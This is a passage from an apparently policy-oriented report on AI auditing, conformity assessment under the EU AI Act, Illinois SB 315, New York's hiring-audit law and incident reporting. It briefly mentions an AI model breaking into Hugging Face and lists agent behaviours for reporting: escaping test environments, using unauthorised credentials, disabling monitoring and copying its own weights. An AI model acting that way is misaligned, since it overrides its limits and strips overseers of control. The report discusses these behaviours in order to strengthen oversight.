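Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall in emissions. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The board reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither plants nor officials could choose who audits whom.

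The experiment tested the four measures only as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would get more work even if someone checked a few reports. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors too little money to do the job.

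In AI audits, repeat checks would work better for tests than for opinions about management. A pollution reading has a right answer, which a second engineer can measure a few days later. The parental-leave test is similar, as long as the company has kept the model and the auditor has kept the CVs. But whether a laboratory's managers listen to its safety staff is a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors could well disagree about it.

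Auditors of frontier AI probably face at least as strong a conflict of interest as those in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants. There are few large AI developers, so an auditor that offended one of them could lose a large share of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an example of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

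### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the results and notified candidates. The CV screener would be a typical case.

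The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. Its main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. American employment lawyers traditionally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

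The ratio can also miss discrimination within a group. Suppose the CV screener passes 20% of applicants who took parental leave and 30% of all others. If one woman in five but no man has taken leave, the tool passes 28% of women and 30% of men. The impact ratio is 0.93, which is above 0.8, although the tool cuts the chances of applicants who took leave by a third.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3% of employers. Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether this describes their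 hiring. Two companies could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. A missing report may therefore be a breach or may be lawful, and the paper takes its title from this ambiguity.

Nearly all of the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private because a published audit can become evidence in a discrimination suit. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* notes that a lawsuit or a federal case could cost much more. Auditors also had limited ability to investigate, because most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the software.

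New York's state comptroller, its chief financial watchdog, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP also hadn't consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including the use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

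The law's drafters could have easily avoided some of these problems. Requiring employers to file a short statement explaining why a tool falls outside the law would have let officials distinguish exempt employers from those that ignored the rules, and fine employers whose statements were wrong. A central register would have saved the students from searching hundreds of websites. A city would have found it harder to impose duties on vendors, because many are based elsewhere.

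### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required audits on a larger scale. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and an auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The law also limits the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose their auditors.

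Companies published the first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms had carried out many of the audits. Several major platforms received a negative overall opinion, but under the Commission's audit rules a single failed duty is enough for one. A platform with a gap in its published statistics could therefore receive the same verdict as one that had neglected children's safety, and readers had to work through long reports to tell the difference.

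Critics objected most to how auditors handled the law's broadest duties. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, but the law does not specify how much reduction is enough. With no outside benchmark, auditors tended to use the platform's own definitions and procedures. They could confirm that a company had carried out a risk assessment without establishing whether it was any good.

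The follow-up is stricter than in New York. A platform whose audit is not fully positive must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, either describing what it has done or justifying a different approach. The Commission receives these responses and can fine the platform if it has broken the law.

### New duties in Illinois and under the Code of Practice

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It was the first to require yearly outside audits, and did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a possible move from disclosure to verification and compares its audits with those under the Digital Services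 Act.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, imposes an audit duty on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including that of affiliated companies. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

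The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes or copies. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

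The Act deals well with in-house models. It requires a company's safety framework, the document that sets out its approach for managing catastrophic risks, to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The auditor therefore has a reason to ask about models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company decide which abilities are too dangerous and what to do about them, so the company writes most of the standard for its own audit. A company with lax limits could pass every year. An auditor would still catch a company that set strict limits and ignored them. The audit report could then become evidence against the company, because the Act also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework.

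Officials will have trouble judging the auditor's work. They receive the redacted report, and the copy they can request is subject to the same redactions for trade secrets and security. The company can also replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the following year, because the ban on result-based fees covers only the current contract. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

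In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models that sign the Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. A provider may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Signatories also commit to giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

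The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But a provider that offers low fees and poor access will find fewer of them, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms it offered. The Code's evaluators mainly test models, while auditors in Illinois will mainly check whether companies follow their own procedures. A large developer that sells in both the EU and Illinois would undergo both, and a regulator would learn much more from the two reports together than from either alone.

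### Making auditors more independent

Random assignment addresses the problem that Gujarat exposed, because auditors gain nothing from a reputation for leniency if clients cannot choose them. It would also stop developers from commissioning many audits and publishing only one. However, few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and a random draw might pick one with expertise in chatbots but not in biological weapons. A regulator could draw from a short list of qualified lead auditors and let the one selected hire specialists. Developers would need a right to object to an auditor, for instance one that also advises a competitor, but only for reasons that the regulator accepts. Each appointment should last several years, since a new auditor would spend much of the first year learning how the company works.

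Developers could pay their fees into a common fund, which would then pay the auditors. The auditors' fees have to be high enough to cover proper work, or they will skimp as they did in Gujarat. A fixed fee also tempts auditors to cut corners, because they earn the same for doing less. Suppose an auditor can save $400,000 by skipping half the tests, and an inspector repeats one audit in five and always notices the skipped tests. Skipping them is profitable on average unless getting caught costs the auditor more than $2 million. That is about twice the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, so forfeiting one fee would not be enough of a penalty. The inspector would need the power to exclude the auditor from future work.

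A public overseer should do this. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would leave the audits mostly to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because one institution should not hold all the power over AI. They concede that conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing despite the reforms. An overseer that only reads reports will achieve little, as DCWP's single finding in 32 audits suggests. It has to repeat some of the audit work, which requires the unredacted reports that Illinois allows companies to withhold.

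Accreditation, a formal check that an auditor is qualified, is easier to introduce. It would help buyers in a new market where anyone can claim expertise, and it could have separate grades for cybersecurity or biology. But the auditors in Gujarat were accredited, and 29% of their ordinary audits were false. Accreditation shows that an auditor can find faults, but it doesn't show whether the auditor has a financial incentive to report them. If the requirements are too demanding, accreditation also reduces the number of auditors and leaves the market to a few large firms. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the field only about a year and a half to build the expertise that the Illinois law requires.

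These measures all concern auditors with a contract. Outsiders without one also find faults, and a company can respond by closing their accounts or threatening to sue. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to those who follow established good practice, so that it doesn't also protect careless or malicious testers. The conditions could include stopping once the fault is proven, leaving other people's data alone and giving the company time to repair the fault before publishing the findings. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already promise not to sue good-faith evaluators who keep to agreed conditions, but that promise doesn't bind companies that haven't signed.

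## Assessing a system before it is sold: the EU's conformity procedure

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold, to show that the system meets the legal requirements. The company that wants to sell the system usually carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors are involved mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products like medical devices that already needed outside checks. The procedure applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models, so the agent from the first section needs no conformity assessment unless its developer intends it for a high-risk use.

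### From classification to the CE mark

A provider goes through seven steps, which become compulsory in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

1. It classifies the system by checking the product laws in Annex I and the list of uses in Annex III.
2. It makes the system meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, from risk management to cybersecurity.
3. It sets up a quality management system under Article 17. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, which also state who is responsible for what.
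4. It chooses an assessment route under Article 43 and completes the assessment.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the system meets the requirements, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
6. It affixes the CE mark, the two letters that also appear on toys and kettles. For software the mark can be digital.
7. It registers an Annex III system in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those on police and border systems are not.

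Only the assessment in Article 43 can involve an outsider before the system is sold. Under that Article, an Annex III system is assessed either by its provider, through internal control (Annex VI), or by a notified body (Annex VII), an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Internal control applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. In practice, notified bodies assess only systems in the eighth area, biometrics.

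### The CV screener under internal control

Annex VI is only a few sentences long. It requires the software company to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, examine its own technical documentation to see whether the CV screener meets the requirements, and check that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation.

Suppose the company does this conscientiously. Its staff list the risks, including the possibility that the screener marks down parents. They check the training data, which consists of past hiring decisions, for signs that employers turned parents away. They may also want to check for ethnic bias, which requires data that EU law normally protects. Article 4a, which the EU added in 2026, lets them use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, as long as they restrict access and delete the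 data afterwards.

They then run the parental-leave test from the previous section and, like the auditor, find that 94% of pairs pass, short of the 99% the auditor required. But the Act sets no threshold, and Article 9 requires only that the provider judge the remaining risk acceptable. A company that had written 90% into its risk plan could pass the same product, sign the declaration and affix the CE mark without making a false statement about its tests.

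Nobody outside the company has to see the test results before the sale. The public can read the declaration and the instructions for use in the database, and the instructions must state how accurate the system is. The technical documentation stays with the company until an authority asks for it.

This arrangement is defensible because the provider knows the system best, outside assessors are scarce, and makers of many ordinary products have assessed their own products for decades. The EU chose to limit the role of professional certifiers, at least at first, because they had little experience with AI outside product safety, according to a recital in the original Act. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to the other areas of Annex III without a new law.

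The comparison with ordinary products is limited, because a software company that assesses its own system chooses both the measurement and the limit. A toy maker, by contrast, can measure the lead in its paint against a legal limit, and anyone with a laboratory can repeat the measurement. Internal control therefore works much better where a standard specifies what to measure and what limit to apply.

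### Face recognition and the notified body

A second imaginary company sells cameras that recognise banned football fans at a stadium's gates. This is remote biometric identification, the category with its own detailed logging rules. (A phone that unlocks for its owner falls outside this category because it only verifies one person's identity.) In this example, data protection law allows the stadium to use the cameras.

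Article 43 lets this provider choose internal control as well, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so for now the company would need a notified body. Once they exist, biometric companies will be able to assess themselves too, and few companies could end up using a notified body under Annex III.

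Under Annex VII, the company chooses a notified body and declares that it has not applied to another one. The body audits the company's quality management system and examines its technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have failed.

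If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years and can be renewed after a new assessment. If the body refuses to issue a certificate, it must tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the company to find a more lenient one. A system that fails because of its training data has to be retrained before the company applies again.

Good assessors would spend much of their time on figures that look better than they are. Suppose the cameras wrongly match different faces only once in a million comparisons. If 30,000 people come to a game and the database holds 500 banned fans, the system makes 15 million comparisons and raises about 15 false alarms. If ten banned fans turn up and the system recognises nine of them, 15 of the 24 alarms are false. Now suppose the error rate is ten times higher for an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of the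 crowd than for everyone else. That group would account for about 15 false alarms, more than the rest of the crowd combined. The company could correctly report the average error rate in its documentation without mentioning the difference between groups, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the test data.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body, so the provider does not choose its assessor.

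| Stage | CV screener | Stadium cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Company alone | Company alone |
| Quality management | Company alone | Notified body audits it |
| Documentation and tests | Company alone | Notified body examines them and can run its own tests |
| Declaration and CE mark | Company signs | Company signs; the mark carries the notified body's number |
| Registration | Public can read the entry | Public can read the entry |
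| After sale | Authorities can inspect | Authorities can inspect; notified body audits periodically |

### AI inside regulated products

Annex I lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the assessment already required by the product law also covers the AI Act's requirements. A company that sells software for detecting tumours in scans would go to a notified body for medical devices, which would check the software against both laws. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into the rules for each sector.

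The 2026 amendments rewrote Article 43(3), which governs the products in Section A. Assessors must now check the provider's quality management system as well as the product, and keep auditing that system afterwards. If an AI system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the provider follows the procedure in the product law. The new text also clarifies, after concern from manufacturers, that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself force them to use a notified body. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

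Machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation and have them in force by August 2028. The European Union wants them to give a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. This spares makers of industrial robots from two overlapping sets of rules. But nobody can yet read the requirements that will replace the AI Act's, and other industries may well ask for the same treatment. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for Section A products because the product law already offers equivalent protection.

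Several changes are meant to increase the supply of notified bodies. An organisation that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for this. An organisation that works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Applicants must also state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess, using a new list of codes that includes agents under emerging technologies.

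Existing notified bodies for products may assess AI systems before they are designated under the Act, if their independence and competence have already been checked. They must apply for designation within 18 months of the amendments' entry into force, by late January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power to assess AI systems also lasts for those 18 months. It would then expire six months before the Annex I rules begin, and would help only manufacturers who want an early assessment. The Article sets the date only as a deadline for applying, which makes more sense.

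The new Article 75(1e) also makes the AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises. Few systems will qualify, since the rule excludes most regulated products, but one might be a call-centre tool that infers customers' emotions and runs on its developer's own general-purpose model. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly but presumably no longer chooses it, which would remove one of the incentives for leniency that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. This arrangement would be worth extending to all notified-body assessments.

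### Where the standards stand

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a harmonised standard can specify how to measure it. Companies do not have to follow such standards, but those that do are presumed to comply, so an authority that disputes their compliance has to show why.

A standard has this effect only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Experts on a committee of CEN and CENELEC draft the standard, and national standards bodies collect comments and vote. After the standard is published, the Commission checks that the text accurately reflects the law before citing it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

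Only the standard on quality management has been adopted so far. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October, after the Commission's decision. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists the standards on risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data sets as drafts, along with the one on logging. The framework for conformity assessment is also a draft. Companies therefore have a standard to follow for organising their work, but none yet for how well their products must perform.

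The risk-management standard may not fill this gap even when it is finished. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards institute, explains that the draft makes providers set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The software company could therefore follow the standard and keep its threshold of 90%. Leaving the levels open is reasonable, since no single number would suit both a hiring tool and a tumour detector. But the EU could ask for separate standards for particular uses, and hiring would be a good place to start.

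DIN took public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026, only seven weeks before CEN-CENELEC's end-of-year target. A delay of a few months would still leave companies time before December 2027. If the standards bodies fail altogether, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules with a similar legal effect.

It matters who writes standards that set how much unequal treatment is acceptable, because that decision is not purely technical. A civil society organisation complained in July 2025 that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or meeting minutes, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The organisation also accused the Commission of failing to ensure a balanced mix of participants. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November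 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). She still asked the Commission for more openness from the standards bodies, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

Reading the standards can also cost money. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk-management draft. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them.

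### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body in 1997. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality management system and its design documents. Its auditors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. The auditors never inspected the business records or had an implant tested. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports that implants were rupturing.

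A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can claim damages from them.

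Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later. In 2020, in another patient's case, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts disagreed for years, until an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has correctly maintained throughout that PIP deceived it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

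In 2013, while the litigation was still under way, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and compare the amount of approved raw material a manufacturer buys with the number of products it makes. The medical devices regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests of sample products, and limited how long the same lead auditor can deal with one manufacturer. It also tightened the supervision of notified bodies. In 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines for older devices, partly because notified bodies could not keep up with the work the stricter rules created.

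One fraud does not establish how often notified bodies fail. But PIP passed every audit for a decade while the auditors did roughly what the law then required, so the case is strong evidence against a procedure that consists of reading documents and making announced visits. The AI Act has learned only part of this lesson. Its Annex VII gives notified bodies access to premises and lets them run further tests during their periodic audits, but does not mention unannounced visits. (AI in medical devices still benefits from the stricter rules of the 2017 regulation.)

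For software, the equivalent of the wrong gel is a version that differs from the one the assessors examined, which is easier to detect than a fraud with silicone. The notified body could keep a hash of the certified model and compare it, without notice, with a hash of the model running at the stadium. An inspector or a secure processor would have to calculate the second hash, because the company could falsify it.

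### Classifying a system out of the high-risk rules

If a provider decides that its system is not high-risk, no notified body assesses it. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment.

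Hiring software offers examples of each. One tool might convert CVs into a uniform format, another polish a rejection letter a recruiter has written, a third alert a manager when a recruiter's decisions suddenly change, and a fourth translate applications. Putting these tools through the full procedure would cost money and protect hardly anyone.

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. The CV screener profiles every applicant, so the software company could not claim the exemption by calling its rankings "preparatory" and pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision. A tool that only checks whether applicants for a driving job hold a licence is harder to classify, and its provider makes the initial classification.

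That provider must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but the final amendments kept it in a reduced form. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of why the exemption applies or list the countries where they sell the system. They must still name the condition they rely on, and authorities can request the full assessment. The change spares companies a few lines of text they have already written for their own files, but it removes the easiest way for journalists and rejected applicants to spot a bad argument for an exemption.

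Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a provider has misclassified a system must evaluate the system and, if the evaluation confirms the misclassification, order the provider to comply. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules can be fined. Authorities may also check systems in the database on their own initiative, but they need enough staff to do so. An authority that had 5,000 exemptions to watch and examined 100 a year would take 50 years to examine them all. It would do better to start with products that are marketed as able to "find the best candidates" but described in the database as performing a narrow procedural task.

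A provider can avoid even registration by claiming that its product has no use listed in Annex III, like the software company that sells its screener as a document sorter. Such a product never enters the database, so authorities have to find it through complaints, advertisements or the employers who use it.

### Emergencies and older systems

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a system onto the market before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. For example, a hospital might need software during an epidemic to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The permission is temporary, and the authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. Other member states and the Commission can object within 15 days.

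In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can use a system before asking for permission. If permission is then refused, they must stop using it at once and discard the results. The rule is sensible in principle, but officers who have already arrested someone because of a face match will still know who that person is. The exception seems hard to avoid, and publishing the number of such cases every year would make it harder to abuse.

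A much larger group of systems will escape assessment because they are already on sale. One sale before the rules start exempts later copies, so companies have a reason to release a product in November 2027 that they might otherwise have tested until January. They also have a reason to leave old designs alone. If removing the bias against parents required a significant redesign, the software company would have to put the repaired screener through the whole procedure, but it could keep selling the biased one under the old rules. Legislators could have avoided this by ending the exemption on a set date for every system, as they did for systems meant for public authorities.

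### Systems that keep changing

Conformity assessment developed around products that stay the same after leaving the factory, but an AI provider may retrain its model every month. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke reproduces the definition, which covers a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

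A provider does not need a new assessment for changes that it planned in advance and described in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. This makes sense for a screener that learns from new hiring decisions, because otherwise each update could require a new assessment. But a vague plan, such as "We will improve the model regularly", would cover almost any change. A useful plan would state what the company may change, which tests each update must pass, and what happens if an update fails. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts plans of this kind for medical AI but reviews them before the product is sold, whereas under the EU's internal control procedure the software company approves its own plan.

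Small updates can also add up. Suppose every monthly update widens the average gap between parents and other applicants by 0.2 points, and the company's plan allows an update to differ from the previous version by up to 0.5 points. Each update passes, but after a year the gap has grown by 2.4 points, more than the 2 points the auditor in the previous section would have tolerated. The company should therefore compare every update with the version it originally assessed, as well as with the previous month's.

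If the screener runs on another firm's general-purpose model and that firm replaces the model, the screener may rank applicants differently even though the software company has changed none of its own code. The company could hardly have described an unknown model in its original plan. Its safest course is to fix the model's version by contract and treat a replacement as a substantial modification unless tests show that compliance is unaffected.

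The stadium-camera company must tell its notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. The software company makes that decision itself, and an authority will learn of a mistake only if it checks the product after sale.

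## Finding dangerous systems in time: reports, inspections and staff

An authority with the power to test any product still needs to know which ones to test. A warning may come from the provider, a customer, an employee, an outside expert or an inspector. In 2026, two of the clearest warnings about AI agents came from researchers who had no official role and no access to the company concerned.

### The provider's own monitoring

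Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale (*post-market monitoring*). The provider must collect data on the system's performance from deployers and other sources, and use the data to check that the system still meets the legal requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Article 72 does not cover general-purpose models, but providers of these models that sign the Code of Practice promise to monitor them.

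The company behind the CV screener is best placed to notice that parents are getting poor results, but it has little reason to look. If it finds a problem, it has to repair the product and perhaps tell an authority, whereas not looking lets it truthfully say that it knows of none.

In a good monitoring plan, the company therefore commits in advance to what it will measure and how it will respond. It could promise to compare every month how often applicants with and without a career break reach a recruiter, and to investigate if those with a break do so less than 90% as often as the others. In the earlier example, they reached a recruiter only 67% as often (20% against 30%), so the company would have to investigate after the first month.

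### Deadlines for serious incidents

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 73 will require providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incidents happened. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than a set number of days after becoming aware of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

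Under Article 55, a provider whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must already tell the AI Office about serious incidents, but only "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists.

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
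| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Both regimes accept an incomplete first report. A company rarely understands an incident within two days. Signatories of the Code then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report analysing its causes within 60 days after resolving it. They must keep the records for at least five years. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

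Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A similar rule stops people from moving the wreckage after a plane crash, but the rule is easier to follow with software because the provider can keep a copy of the faulty version and repair the one in use.

### A definition that waits for harm

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table, except the cybersecurity breach, which only the Code includes. An agent that breaks into a power station's controls but changes nothing has probably not caused a serious incident under the Act. The AI Office would be entitled to a report if the break-in caused a power cut.

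The definition has some exceptions. A breach of fundamental-rights law counts without proof of further damage, so a provider would have to report that its CV screener discriminates, although the screener would already have turned applicants away by then. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", which includes some unlawful practices that are likely to harm people in several member states, even if they have not yet done so.

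Article 20 goes further by requiring a provider to investigate and inform the authority immediately when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if nobody has been harmed yet. This is the Act's best early-warning duty, but it sets no deadline in days and depends on the provider's view of what counts as a risk. It also does not apply to general-purpose models, so the developer of the agent has no equivalent duty.

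For models, it is uncertain even how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one for future incidents. The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation uses a broader definition, which covers incidents that led, "might have led or might lead" to death or serious injury. Legislators could add the same words to the AI Act.

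### How aviation learns from near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would report more readily to an agency that could not take away their licences, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it roughly 100,000 reports a year.

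Several conditions make the system work. NASA removes the reporter's name before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has committed no other violation in the past five years. Reporters also benefit because NASA sends out alerts and publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons.

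Aviation in the EU also has compulsory reports. Under a 2014 regulation, pilots and other staff normally have 72 hours to report certain events that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrected them. An AI law could likewise combine compulsory reports from companies with confidential ones from individuals.

Anonymity is the hardest part to copy. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, so a report about a confusing chart could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and people in the field would guess which one had lost track of a thousand agents. An AI scheme could still hide the name of the engineer who sent the report, but it would have to promise the company leniency instead. For example, the regulator could waive the fine for a near miss that the company reported promptly and impose a heavy fine for one that it concealed.

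If regulators are lenient, a careless company could report the same failure every month and never be penalized. Regulators could address this by adapting the FAA's five-year condition, so that a company would lose its protection if it let a failure happen again after reporting it and promising to fix it.

Regulators could also drown in reports. If an agent carries out a million tasks a day and disobeys its instructions in one of every 100,000, its developer would have 3,650 reports to write a year, most of them trivial. It would be better to require an immediate report only for a short list of events, whether or not they did any harm:

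- an agent leaves its test environment or reaches the internet without permission,
- it uses login details that nobody gave it,
- it disables monitoring or deletes logs, or
- it copies its own weights.

For everything else, a monthly count with a few examples would be enough. Under the Code of Practice, companies provide data on near misses only as part of the report on a serious incident, so the AI Office learns about these warnings after the incident, when the company could have passed them on earlier.

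### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But regulators heard about several other incidents much later or from someone else.

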